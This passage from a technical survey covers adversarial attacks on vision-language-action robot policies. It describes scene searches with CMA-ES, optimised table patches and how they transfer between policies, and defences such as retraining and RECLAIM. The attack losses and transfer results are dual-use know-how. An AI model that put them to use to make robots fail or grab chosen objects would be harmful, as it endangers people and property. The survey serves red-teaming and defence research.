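$$C\leftarrow(1-c)\,C+c\sum_i w_i\,y_i y_i^{\top}$$

where $c$ sets how quickly the shape changes. The full algorithm also uses a record of the mean's recent moves.

Take a search for the worst place to lay a magazine on a table. The mean starts at the centre, (0, 0), the step size is 10 cm, and $C$ is the identity matrix, so the candidates spread equally in all directions. Six candidates score as follows:

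| Position (cm) | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | Task fails | 940 |
| (6, 10) | Task succeeds | −55 |
| (14, 4) | Task succeeds | −60 |
| (−8, 3) | Task succeeds | −85 |
| (3, −9) | Task succeeds | −90 |
| (−5, −12) | Task succeeds | −95 |

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the best three, the new mean is (9.6, 7.8), so the next six magazines will be placed around the spot where the task failed. With $c = 0.3$, the covariance between the two coordinates rises from 0 to about 0.21, so the new positions will spread a little more along the diagonal from the near left to the far right than across it.

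CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so the failing candidate's score of 940 has the same effect as a score of −50 would if the ranking stayed the same. The three successful candidates at the bottom of the ranking still help by steering the search away from their side of the table.

Liu and colleagues draw 10 candidates per round for up to 50 rounds. With one rollout per candidate, one search takes up to 500 rollouts.

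### What the search found on LIBERO

Liu and colleagues ran separate searches for three kinds of change:

- **Rotation.** They turn important objects in the scene to any angle about all three axes, which includes a cup lying on its side.
- **Light.** They move a lamp and change its radius and brightness, within limits that rule out a completely white or black image.
- **Picture.** They lay an ordinary image, such as a barcode or an everyday photograph, on the table and change only its position.

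The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over LIBERO's four suites. "Random" means Liu and colleagues drew the parameters at random, without a search.

| Policy | Normal scene | Rotation, random | Rotation, searched | Light, random | Light, searched | Picture, random | Picture, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 38.0 | 63.0 | 33.0 | 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
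| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 | 88.0 | 12.5 | 34.5 | 14.3 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 |

Rotating objects caused the most failures, but these failure rates are the hardest to interpret because some rotations may make the task impossible, such as putting something into an upside-down bowl. Random rotations made 35% to 56% of rollouts fail, and searching for harmful rotations raised that to 68% to 88%. Liu and colleagues limit the range of each parameter, but they don't describe any test of whether a planner or a person could still do the task in the rotated scene. The rates from the search are therefore an upper limit on how often the policy was at fault.

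The picture is better evidence that position alone can matter, because it lies flat on the table without obstructing the robot or hiding anything it needs to see, and Liu and colleagues did not optimise its colours. In a random position, it raised the failure rate by 7 to 16 percentage points. Moving it to the position found by the search added another 34 to 50 points. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, an optimised patch likewise did far more harm under the object to be moved than in a corner of the table.

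The searched light hardly affected π0.5, but it made nearly two thirds of OpenVLA's rollouts fail.

The scenes that caused failures occupied a small part of the possible range. CMA-ES returns a distribution of scenes, and Liu and colleagues tested wider versions of it. At the original width, π0.5 failed in 98% of rollouts on the Spatial suite with rotated objects and in 75% with the picture. At ten times the width, the rates fell to 18% and 17%, about the same as for random changes, so an attacker would have to reproduce the scene fairly precisely. Liu and colleagues also report failures from all three kinds of change on a real arm, along with jerky, oscillating movements.

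### A rare failure and a high average

A policy can have an excellent average and still be easy to break. Suppose that 2% of all arrangements make a policy fail every time, and the other 98% never do. A benchmark with random scenes will report a success rate of about 98%. Someone who tries 200 random arrangements finds at least one that fails with probability

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$$

This person doesn't need CMA-ES. A guided search becomes useful when bad arrangements are much rarer. If only one arrangement in 1,000 makes the policy fail, 200 random tries have an 18% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 tries to reach 95%. Even then, a guided search helps only if scenes similar to a bad one also disturb the policy a little, because otherwise the scores can't guide CMA-ES towards it.

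The example also affects how to read the results of *Eva-VLA*. The random columns give the average failure rate over random scenes, whereas a search keeps the worst scenes it finds. The gap shows that bad scenes exist, but not that CMA-ES finds them faster than 500 random tries would. A fair comparison would give random search the same number of rollouts and keep its worst scene.

### Why a failing scene has to be run again

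A single failure may not be due to how the objects were placed. Diffusion and flow-matching policies act partly at random, so the same arrangement can lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next. On a real robot, the grip, the light and the exact position of the objects also vary between attempts.

Suppose the policy in the example also fails by chance in 4% of rollouts in harmless scenes. Among 200 random arrangements, about 4 are truly bad and 196 are harmless, and about 8 of the harmless ones will fail by chance. Two thirds of the failing scenes are then false alarms. A search for high-scoring arrangements makes this worse because it selects chance failures along with real weaknesses.

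Rerunning the twelve suspicious scenes five times each takes only 60 rollouts and removes nearly all of the false alarms. In a harmless scene, the policy would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of failing at least four of the five new runs. If the policy fails about half the time in a scene, five runs are too few to measure the failure rate, and even 20 runs leave a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points.

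Repeated trials can also be part of the search. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which searches for object shapes that defeat a policy, runs each candidate shape in a batch of parallel simulations with random starting poses to estimate reliably how well the policy performs. This takes more computation per candidate but stops the search from pursuing shapes that caused failures only by chance.

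A policy that involves no randomness, such as OpenVLA, can fail identically every time in a simulator, so each object's position should vary by a few millimetres between repeated runs. If the failure disappears, it is of little use to an attacker, who can't put a mug in exactly the same place each time.

### Editing the picture instead of the room

Each test of a new arrangement on a real robot takes a person's time. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict the result from edited photographs. Their method, RoboART, has five steps:

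1. Take the first camera images of ordinary episodes that the policy did not see in training.
2. Instruct an image generator in words to change one thing, for example to add a black bin at the edge of the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four results or discards them all.
3. Pass each edited image through the policy's own encoder and measure the distance between the resulting embedding and the nearest embeddings of normal images.
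4. Flag the image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of unedited images it flags equals the policy's normal failure rate.
5. Predict that the success rate will equal the share of edited images without a flag.

For example, both policies in the test succeeded in about 65% of normal trials, so the threshold flags about 35% of normal images. If it flags 90 of 100 images with a raised table, the predicted success rate is 10%.

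Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real arm. They varied twelve conditions, including the colour of the light, the colour and height of the table, and whether a bin, a laptop, a candle or a person was present. They tested two policies, a standard diffusion policy and one that combined a diffusion policy with a motion planner.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
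|---|---|---|
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real order | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all twelve changes correctly by harm. Its ranking was mostly right, and the order was not obvious in advance. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

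Majumdar and colleagues consider an error of 19 points roughly within the noise, because they measured each real success rate in only about 20 trials. But noise from so few trials would produce an average error of about 9 points, which could explain the hybrid policy's result but only about half of the standard policy's error.

The method measures how unfamiliar the first image is to the policy, so it misses anything that image doesn't show, such as an object's weight. It can also miss an obstacle in the arm's path that looks ordinary in the first image and causes trouble only later. The editor changes each camera's image separately, so a bin added to the overhead and wrist views doesn't have a consistent shape or position. A person chooses the changes, and the method doesn't search for worse ones.

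### Hidden, blocked or misled

A distractor can make a task fail by hiding the target, blocking the arm, or misleading the policy about what to do. A hidden target or a blocked path would make the task harder for any robot, but picking up a screwdriver instead of a spoon shows a weakness in the policy itself.

In Rasouli and colleagues' tests, success dropped steeply until distractors covered about 20% of the target, then levelled off for most policies, though SpatialVLA reached zero at the highest coverage. Their summary table lists π0's success as 34.6% with a fully visible target and 12.4% with a partly hidden one. These must be shares of all scenes, because they add up to π0's overall success rate of 47.0%, so they don't measure how much harder the scenes with a partly hidden target were.

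To test obstruction in *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles in the space the arms sweep through during a successful demonstration. In 80 simulated two-arm tasks, they added 6 to 15 objects per scene, mostly tall ones such as bottles and plant pots. They counted a collision when a non-target object moved more than 1 cm or turned more than about 6 degrees, or when the robot pressed hard on the furniture.

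| Policy | Success, clear | Success, obstructed | Collisions, clear | Collisions, obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 12% | 32% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 15% | 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 9% | 39% |

Six obstacles were enough to cause most of the drop in success rate, even though half of the policies' training demonstrations contained obstacles. On a subset of twelve tasks, the success rate of a version of π0.5 trained only on clear scenes fell from 71% to 24%. Replacing the obstacles with kinds unseen in training changed π0.5's success rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the obstacles' positions caused the drop rather than their appearance.

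A policy can touch an object and still succeed, so contact alone does not show that the object blocked the robot's path. In Rasouli and colleagues' cluttered scenes, π0 touched a distractor in about 80% of its successful rollouts. In *RoboPRO*, which defines collisions more strictly, π0.5 had a collision in about 21% of its successful rollouts.

The best evidence that distractors mislead policies comes from Guru and colleagues. Their robots went for the wrong object in 157 labelled rollouts and hit a distractor on the way to the right one in only 26. Rasouli and colleagues also saw robots go for the wrong object. In one case, a robot grasped a blue tin of meat instead of a green can of 7UP.

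A simulator could separate the causes of failure more cleanly, because it can change what the cameras see without changing what the arm can touch. If the policy succeeds when the arm can pass through the distractors but the cameras still show them, the distractors were blocking its path. If it succeeds when the distractors stay solid but are removed from the images, the problem was visual. The simulator can then narrow down the visual problem by drawing the target in front of the objects that cover it. If the policy now succeeds, the target had been hidden. If it still fails, the other objects were misleading it.

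### Searching over the positions of solid objects

An attacker can also choose where to place obstacles without querying a policy. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) place boxes 5 cm wide to obstruct motion planners, using only the robot's shape and joints and a view of the scene. They sample 15,000 possible arm positions and record how often the arm occupies each 2 cm cube of space, giving more weight to positions where the arm can move freely. They then place each box where it covers the most remaining weight, between the start and the goal but at least 10 cm from both.

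In one hard case, a single box placed this way reduced a planner's success rate to 71%, while a randomly placed box, or one placed by an earlier method that queries a planner, left it close to 100%. The planner had the boxes' positions, so its failures mean a path was hard to find within five seconds. Tang and colleagues also test whether the boxes hinder VLA models, but they choose the positions without running any learned policy, so the search can't exploit a policy's tendency to reach for the wrong object.

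Little work optimises the positions of ordinary solid objects directly against a learned policy. The searches in *Eva-VLA* come close, but they rotate solid objects without changing their positions, and move only a flat picture. Two other papers from 2026, *RedVLA* and *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, are about finding physical scenes in which VLA models fail. The second uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of high-scoring solutions that differ from one another, whereas CMA-ES converges on one region. A varied collection of bad scenes is more useful than the single worst one for testing a robot before deployment. Liu and colleagues have found that retraining on bad scenes reduces such failures but does not eliminate them.

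## Does a patch made for one policy work on another?

A patch made for one policy sometimes works on another. Its effect on the second policy ranges from making nearly every attempt fail to doing no more harm than noise. Patches transfer most reliably between policies that share an image encoder or are derived from the same model.

How realistic the threat is depends largely on whether a patch made for one policy works on another. Most of the attacks described so far need gradients through the policy under attack, called the victim, and an outsider rarely has its weights. They may well have the public model that the robot's owner started from. They can optimise a patch on that model, called the source, and hope it also works on the victim. If this always worked, anyone who could download OpenVLA could attack a great many robots without having to steal weights or query a robot many thousands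 of times.

### What two policies may have in common

Many policies begin with an image encoder that somebody else trained. OpenVLA, for example, combines the features of two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If two policies turn a scene into similar features, a pattern that distorts one policy's features should also distort the other's.

To check this, *When Robots Obey the Patch* compared the features of a source and a target policy on the same images. A single linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variance, and the strongest shared directions lined up almost perfectly. Suppose the target's features equal the source's features multiplied by a matrix $A$, plus a remainder that the patch changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If the patch moves the source's features by $\Delta z$, it moves the target's by $\Delta g$, with

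$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any vector. If the source's features move by 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, then a $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ of 0.5 means the target's features move by at least 3. With a $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ of 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. The bound makes transfer plausible, but the paper reports neither $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ nor $\varepsilon$, so we can't use it to predict how much transfer to expect.

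There are also good reasons to expect transfer to fail. A patch trained with a loss on OpenVLA's 256 action bins may rely on quirks of those bins, which policies with continuous actions don't have. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while many newer policies also use a wrist camera, which may give them a view of the task without the patch. Fine-tuning on the owner's demonstrations also changes a policy's features. The small *DRIFT* patch made on π0 reduced the success rate of π0's direct successor, π0.5, by less than 1% relative to runs without the patch.

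### When the encoder is the same

Lu and colleagues tested the case most favourable to transfer with TAPDreamer, their attack on world action models. Several of these policies use the same public encoder, and the attacker needs only that encoder and six images from one task. The attack optimises the patch to maximise the average absolute change in the encoder's output across the whole image, not just under the patch. The patch is a digital overlay in a corner of the fixed camera's view and covers about 6.5% of the policy's input.

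Lu and colleagues optimised one patch for LIBERO and one for RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 simulated two-arm tasks. The table gives success rates.

| Policy | Benchmark | No patch | Noise patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.7% | 81.5% | 0% |
| DreamWAM, without joint prediction | LIBERO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 1.5% |
| DreamWAM, with joint prediction | LIBERO | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1.0% |
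| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 90.9% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.6% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

Every victim has its own noise control, so the optimised pattern clearly caused most of the harm. But this is still in a sense a white-box attack, because the attacker has the exact weights of the victim component that the patch targets.

The encoder contains an attention layer, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another. Before that layer, less than 1% of the change caused by the patch lay outside the area it covered. After it, the share was 71%, compared with less than 1% for a noise patch. The change also pointed in nearly the same direction in every task, with a median cosine of 0.97. Any network that follows the encoder therefore receives a similarly distorted version of the whole scene each time.

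The attack depends on the patch's position. When Lu and colleagues moved the finished LIBERO patch to the other three corners, FastWAM succeeded in 94% to 95% of rollouts, about as often as when they put noise in those corners. They also report that the attack lowered success on a real SO-101 arm from 92% to 0% for FastWAM and from 80% to 20% for DreamWAM, with 50 trials per condition. But the paper's ethics statement describes all the experiments as simulations in which software altered the camera images. Unless this contradiction is resolved, the robot results are weak evidence about printed patches.

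Patches that Lu and colleagues optimised on VLA models hardly transferred to FastWAM. With two such patches, FastWAM succeeded in about 76% of rollouts, five or six percentage points below its success rate with noise.

### Fine-tuned versions of the source

*When Robots Obey the Patch* introduced UPA-RFAS, an attack designed for transfer. Its source is OpenVLA, and the attacker maximises a sum of four terms:

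- The distance term rewards any large change in the image features.
- The contrastive term works much like the contrastive loss in EDPA.
- The attention term makes the instruction's most influential words attend to the patch rather than to the rest of the scene.
- The semantic term makes the patch's features resemble words such as "pick up" or "left" and moves them away from the actual instruction.

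Before each round of patch updates, the attacker finds a faint change to the image that weakens the patch, then updates the patch to work despite that change. The idea comes from image classification, where adversarial examples made on slightly robust models transfer better to other models. Training a robust VLA model would take too much computation, so the attacker uses the faint changes to imitate one.

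The main victim models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned OpenVLA. One version was trained on all four LIBERO suites together, and four others were trained on one suite each. The paper's labels for its two settings, "simulated" and "physical", refer to the images used to optimise the patch. Both sets of tests in the table ran in simulation, with 100 rollouts per suite for the transfer results. "Best earlier patch" is the strongest patch made with the losses of Wang and colleagues.

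| Policy under attack | No patch | Simulated images: best earlier patch | Simulated images: UPA-RFAS | Real images: best earlier patch | Real images: UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, the source | 76.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
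| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

Patches made with the losses of Wang and colleagues work as well as UPA-RFAS patches on the source policy, the one they were made for, but UPA-RFAS patches did far more damage to both kinds of OpenVLA-OFT. A patch's strength on its source policy is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers. Even the UPA-RFAS patches lost much of their effect when transferred.

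The paper gives a random-pattern control only for OpenVLA, where noise lowered success from 76.5% to 71.7%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the weaker patches can partly serve as a control. Three of the six earlier patches made from real images left the single-suite versions succeeding in about 90% of rollouts, so an unfamiliar square of this size need not lower success by more than about seven points. Most of the fall to 61.5% must therefore come from transfer. The same argument doesn't work for π0, where UPA-RFAS lowered success by 6 to 8.5 points and a plain noise patch lowered it by about five in Xu and colleagues' tests. These results give almost no evidence that a patch made on OpenVLA transfers to π0.

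The paper also reports tests with parts of the attack removed one at a time, using patches from real images on the single-suite versions. Removing the two feature terms raised the robot's success rate from 61.5% to 85.8%. Removing the attention term, the semantic term or the faint changes raised it by only one or two points, which is within the noise for 400 rollouts. The shared features therefore account for nearly all of the measured transfer.

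All nine of the paper's real-robot trials failed with the printed patch in view, and the paper treats these results as qualitative. The trials covered several patch positions but did not include a printed noise pattern.

The paper also argues that transfer is harder in the physical setting because real recordings contain more clutter, blur and perspective distortion, so one patch has to work on a wider range of images. Its other reason is that a real robot's mechanics can reduce the effect of wrong commands, but this can't explain the results in the table because those tests didn't use a real robot.

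### The robot arm as a shared feature

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rely on a more specific similarity between policies. They argue that a VLA model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. They train the patch to weaken the features of the whole image, with extra weight where the encoder attends most, which is often the arm. They also train the patch's features to resemble those of the real arm and of words such as "claw". The policy should then plan from the wrong starting point.

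Fu and colleagues optimised a patch on the OpenVLA version for LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested it on eleven other models. Besides OpenVLA, these include UniVLA, which learns a general representation of actions partly from videos without action labels, and CronusVLA, which uses several past frames and predicts continuous actions. The table gives each model's average failure rate over 500 rollouts.

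| Patch | OpenVLA, other three suites | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 34% | 7% | 10% |
| Picture of the arm | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| UADA | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 74% | 21% |

VLA-Hijack transferred to UniVLA but did little to CronusVLA. Its results on UniVLA varied widely, from 25% on the Goal suite to 100% on Object. In the other direction, patches optimised on UniVLA made 78% to 96% of OpenVLA's rollouts fail and 14% to 19% of CronusVLA's, depending on the version of UniVLA. CronusVLA may be more resistant because it uses several frames, but Fu and colleagues do not test this.

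The comparison with earlier attacks probably overstates VLA-Hijack's advantage. When Fu and colleagues optimised UADA patches on real recordings, OpenVLA failed in about 36% of simulated rollouts, hardly more than with noise. Wang and colleagues' UADA patches, optimised on recordings from the same collection, made every rollout fail. Fu and colleagues used 25,000 updates instead of 100,000, which may explain part of the gap. The noise controls don't depend on how well the earlier attacks were tuned, so the evidence of transfer to UniVLA still holds.

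The two papers interpret patches that resemble a gripper in opposite ways. *When Robots Obey the Patch* treats the resemblance as a sign of overfitting to the source policy, whereas Fu and colleagues regard the arm as something all policies recognise. The plain picture of the arm had almost no effect on UniVLA, so looking like an arm to a person is not enough. Fu and colleagues' attack also became nearly as weak as the earlier ones when they stopped weakening the original features. This suggests that the general distortion of the image matters at least as much as the false arm.

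### A loss at the far end of the network

*One Patch, Many Policies* (the attack is called OAPA) transferred to the most varied set of policies. Its source is FastWAM, and its loss acts on the 32 internal vectors, or hidden tokens, that the action module produces just before it reads out the actions. With $H_c$ for the tokens from the clean images and $H_p$ for those from the patched images, the attacker maximises one of two distances:

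$$D_R = \frac{\lVert H_p-H_c\rVert}{\lVert H_c\rVert},\qquad D_C = 1-\cos(H_p,H_c)$$

$D_R$ measures changes in both length and direction, while $D_C$ measures only changes in direction. If the patch doubles every token's length without changing its direction, $D_R$ is 1 and $D_C$ is 0. If the patch rotates every token by 60 degrees without changing its length, $D_R$ is still 1 but $D_C$ is 0.5. Both passes start from the same action noise, so the difference comes from the patch alone.

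The attacker optimises one patch on the ten tasks of the Long suite, placing it under the first movable object named in each task's instruction. The compositing step described earlier puts it into both camera views. In the tests, the simulator renders the patch as a 25 cm square on the table.

The paper also adapted several earlier losses to FastWAM and used them to make patches with the same size and placement. The table shows success rates over 400 rollouts per policy. The OAPA column is for $D_R$, and $D_C$ did about equally well.

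| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | TAPDreamer loss | UPA-RFAS loss | *DRIFT* loss | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, the source | 96% | 62% | 42% | 49% | 41% | 35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 82% | 75% | 45% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 85% | 66% | 55% | 49% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 75% | 49% | 35% | 24% |

All five policies have a random-pattern control. On FastWAM, the optimised patch did 27 points more damage than the random pattern. On the other four policies it did 38 to 52 points more, because the random pattern had harmed them less. A large part of the white-box result therefore comes from FastWAM's sensitivity to an unfamiliar square.

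The TAPDreamer loss barely beat noise on any victim. That is consistent with an attack on one particular encoder, but the patch may also work poorly when the view moves, since it works only at a fixed place in the image. The *DRIFT* loss transferred much better here than in its own paper. So did the UPA-RFAS loss on π0: the policy succeeded in 49% of rollouts here and in at least 83.5% there. On OpenVLA-OFT, however, the UPA-RFAS loss did less harm here than in its own paper, where the source was OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT descends. *DRIFT* had pasted a small square over the gripper, and UPA-RFAS had kept its patch away from the objects. Here both patches were large, lay under the object and had FastWAM as their source. The table can't separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that a loss can transfer well in one set-up and poorly in another. The tablecloth of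 Liu and colleagues also transferred well. They optimised it on OpenVLA-OFT, and it did far more harm to π0.5 than random patterns did.

Transfer to other tasks was uneven. Averaged over the five policies, OAPA lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points more than a random-noise patch did on the Long suite and by 72 points more on Object, but by only 28 more on Goal and 20 more on Spatial. On Spatial, FastWAM itself succeeded slightly more often with the optimised patch (58%) than with the random-noise patch (55%).

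### Moving the patch to another object

Because the patch isn't tied to an object's shape, the attacker can also put it under a different object. *One Patch, Many Policies* tested this on six Long tasks with two movable objects by moving the same patch from under the first object to under the second. Across all five policies, the robot completed 10 of 300 rollouts with the $D_R$ patch and 7 of 300 with the $D_C$ patch. In 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively, it had already handled the first object correctly.

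This supports the claim that the attacker can choose which object the robot will mishandle. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also tested a random pattern in the same place. The TAPDreamer patch gives a rough idea of what noise might do, since it hardly beat noise on the four victims in the main test. With that patch under the second object, the victims succeeded in 58% of rollouts, so an ordinary square there might make a good share of attempts fail, but far fewer than the optimised patch. The experiment also needs a count of where the robot fails without a patch, because a robot that fails a two-part task will often fail in the second part anyway.

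The paper's printed tests add little to the evidence on transfer, because its main text doesn't name the policy that ran the real robot.

### Failure, steering and whole-image changes

All of these transfer results measure task failure. Fu and colleagues transferred patches trained with a targeted loss from OpenVLA to the other models, but they recorded only whether the task failed, not whether the arm showed the targeted behavior.

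Steering should be harder to transfer than failure. The bound on feature movement covers how far the victim's features move, but not in which direction. If $A$ turned every vector by a right angle, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ would be 1 and the victim's features would move at least as far as the source's, apart from the remainder, but in a direction the attacker didn't choose. Any large distortion may be enough to make a robot drop a cup, but making it pick up a particular knife takes a specific distortion. Lee and colleagues' textured bottle gives a small hint of this. Against a policy with a stereo camera, it drew the arm to itself less often, although the overall failure rate hardly changed. OAPA avoids the problem because the attacker chooses the object by moving the sheet of paper, so the pattern only has to cause failure.

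It is not known whether patches transfer better than faint changes to the whole image, because none of the patch papers here tested whether whole-image perturbations transfer. Kalra and colleagues made whole-image perturbations for one behaviour-cloning algorithm and used them on another. These seriously harmed the diffusion policy on the Can task but had little effect on Lift or Square. They could change each pixel only slightly, whereas a patch can use the full range of colours but only in one place. Transfer also matters more to an attacker who uses a patch. Changing the whole image requires access to the camera stream, and someone who has broken into the robot's computer may be able to copy the policy's weights as well, while someone who can only leave a printed sheet on the table depends on transfer.

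## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they hold?

Retraining a policy or cleaning its camera images can restore part of the success that a patch removes. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against patches made for the undefended policy, so the results probably overstate how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Engineers can defend a robot by changing how the policy learns, repairing the image before the policy receives it, or changing the robot's hardware and limiting its movements.

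### Retraining the policy

Xu and colleagues, who made the embedding-disruption patches (EDPA), also retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to ignore them. Retraining minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

Here $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ is the retrained one, $v$ is a clean image, and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with a patch. With $\alpha = 0.5$, both terms count equally. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on the clean image and 16 with the patch, so the loss starts at 18. If retraining moves the two values to 10.5 and 12, the loss falls to about 2.1. The encoder is then much less sensitive to the patch, but its output for the clean image is slightly off. The rest of the policy does not change.

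Xu and colleagues trained the encoder on every intermediate patch the attack produced and restarted the patch from noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder would learn to resist more than one pattern.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the worst scenes their search found. Rasouli and colleagues retrained π0 for a real arm with 45 cluttered demonstrations for each of four skills, in addition to the 42 uncluttered ones they already had. The table gives success rates before and after retraining. The first two teams' rates are calculated from average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

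| Retraining | Test condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | No patch | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| | Noise patch | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| | EDPA patch | 0% | 34.2% |
| | UADA patch | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| | UPA patch | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0.5 | Normal scene | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| | Badly placed picture | 54.5% | 75.7% |
| | Bad light | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| | Badly rotated objects | 14.2% | 43.2% |
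| Rasouli and colleagues, π0 on a real arm | 0 to 16 distractors | 47% | 65% |

Xu and colleagues' retraining removed almost all of the harm from the noise patch, but the retrained OpenVLA still failed in about two thirds of rollouts with an EDPA patch. Learning to ignore a noise patch therefore does not make an encoder safe from an optimised one. The protection also varied by task, with the retrained policy succeeding under the EDPA patch in 61% of rollouts on the Spatial suite but only 9% on Long.

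Both simulated methods lowered success in undisturbed scenes by about one point. The clutter experiment has no separate figure for scenes without distractors. Its new recordings doubled the amount of training data, so some of the gain may come from having more demonstrations of any kind. A fair control would add the same number of uncluttered demonstrations instead. Grasp failures fell only from 29% to 23%, and collisions from 38% to 27%.

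Majumdar and colleagues predicted that their hybrid policy would do worst under blue light, with a blue table and at a changed table height, so they recorded about an hour of demonstrations (roughly 100 trajectories) in each of these conditions. They then retrained the policy on batches with 80% old data and 20% new. Success in those three conditions rose by a factor of two to seven, and it also improved under normal conditions.

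Success rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours, even though the researchers had collected no data for those conditions. This suggests that the policy learned to rely less on colour in general. The multiples look large partly because the starting rates were low. With the changed table height, success started at 10%, so even a sevenfold gain would give only 70%. The researchers did not test adversarial patches.

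In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues defended against attacks on the camera itself by training the policy on clean recordings, then mixing in some with simulated sensor attacks. They report that this made the policy more robust and preserved its performance on clean data. But a laser that saturates the whole sensor leaves no picture, so in that case the training can only teach the policy to depend more on its other camera and its joint readings.

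### Finding the patch and removing it

An owner who can't retrain a policy can try to clean its images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own attention to find a patch, because earlier work had found that patches draw attention away from the arm and the objects. Their method works in four steps:

1. Find the image regions that keep attracting attention over time. Joint readings and the robot's known shape predict where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and the method discounts attention there.
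2. Edit up to five suspicious regions in nine ways, such as greying, blurring or filling in from the surroundings, and run the policy on each edited image.
3. Score each edit by how much attention leaves the region and whether the policy becomes more certain of its next action. A different kind of edit must also leave the policy's attention to the rest of the scene about the same.
4. Keep the best edit for the next 20 control steps, as long as it still passes simple checks, and then compare again.

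If $m_0$ is the share of attention on a region before the edit and $m_c$ the share afterwards, the main part of the score is

$$r_c = \frac{m_0-m_c}{m_0}$$

For example, an edit that cuts a region's share of attention from 40% to 10% scores 0.75. The change in certainty can add or subtract at most 0.3.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA in LIBERO, pasting 50 × 50 pixel patches over the background. They ran 240 rollouts for each kind of patch and 80 without a patch. The table gives success rates.

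| Image | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| UADA patch | 0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA patch | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0% | 54.6% |
| UPA patch | 8.8% | 38.3% |

Against UADA, RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the lost success. *PAD*, an earlier method that finds patches with a separate segmentation model and blacks them out, reached 40.8%. But RECLAIM lowered success when the square was harmless. Roughly three quarters of that drop came from the Long suite, where success with either harmless square fell by 25 points. A long task has more steps in which the defence can erase something the robot needs. On the Spatial suite, success with the grey square also fell, from 80% to 58%.

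When Zhu and colleagues greyed out every suspicious region that the first step proposed, only 7.1% of rollouts succeeded. The success rate was 4.2% when the method chose regions again at every control step without keeping its earlier edits.

On a second policy, NORA, the defence raised the success rate under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% without a patch.

The defence raised the average decision time from 0.27 to 0.55 seconds, but each full comparison took about 5.9 seconds. The 26 comparisons in a 520-step rollout would take about two and a half minutes in total. A simulator waits for the policy during these pauses, but a real arm would have to stop or continue on old commands. A patch that came into view just after a comparison could also affect the policy for almost 20 steps before the next one.

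### Why a guarantee about one label does not protect a robot

Some defences for image classifiers provably prevent a patch from changing the label of some images. *PatchCleanser*, for example, slides a mask across the image so that any patch up to a given size is completely covered at least once. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under one mask can change the defended answer, whatever its colours. Other provable defences restrict how much of the image each internal feature can depend on.

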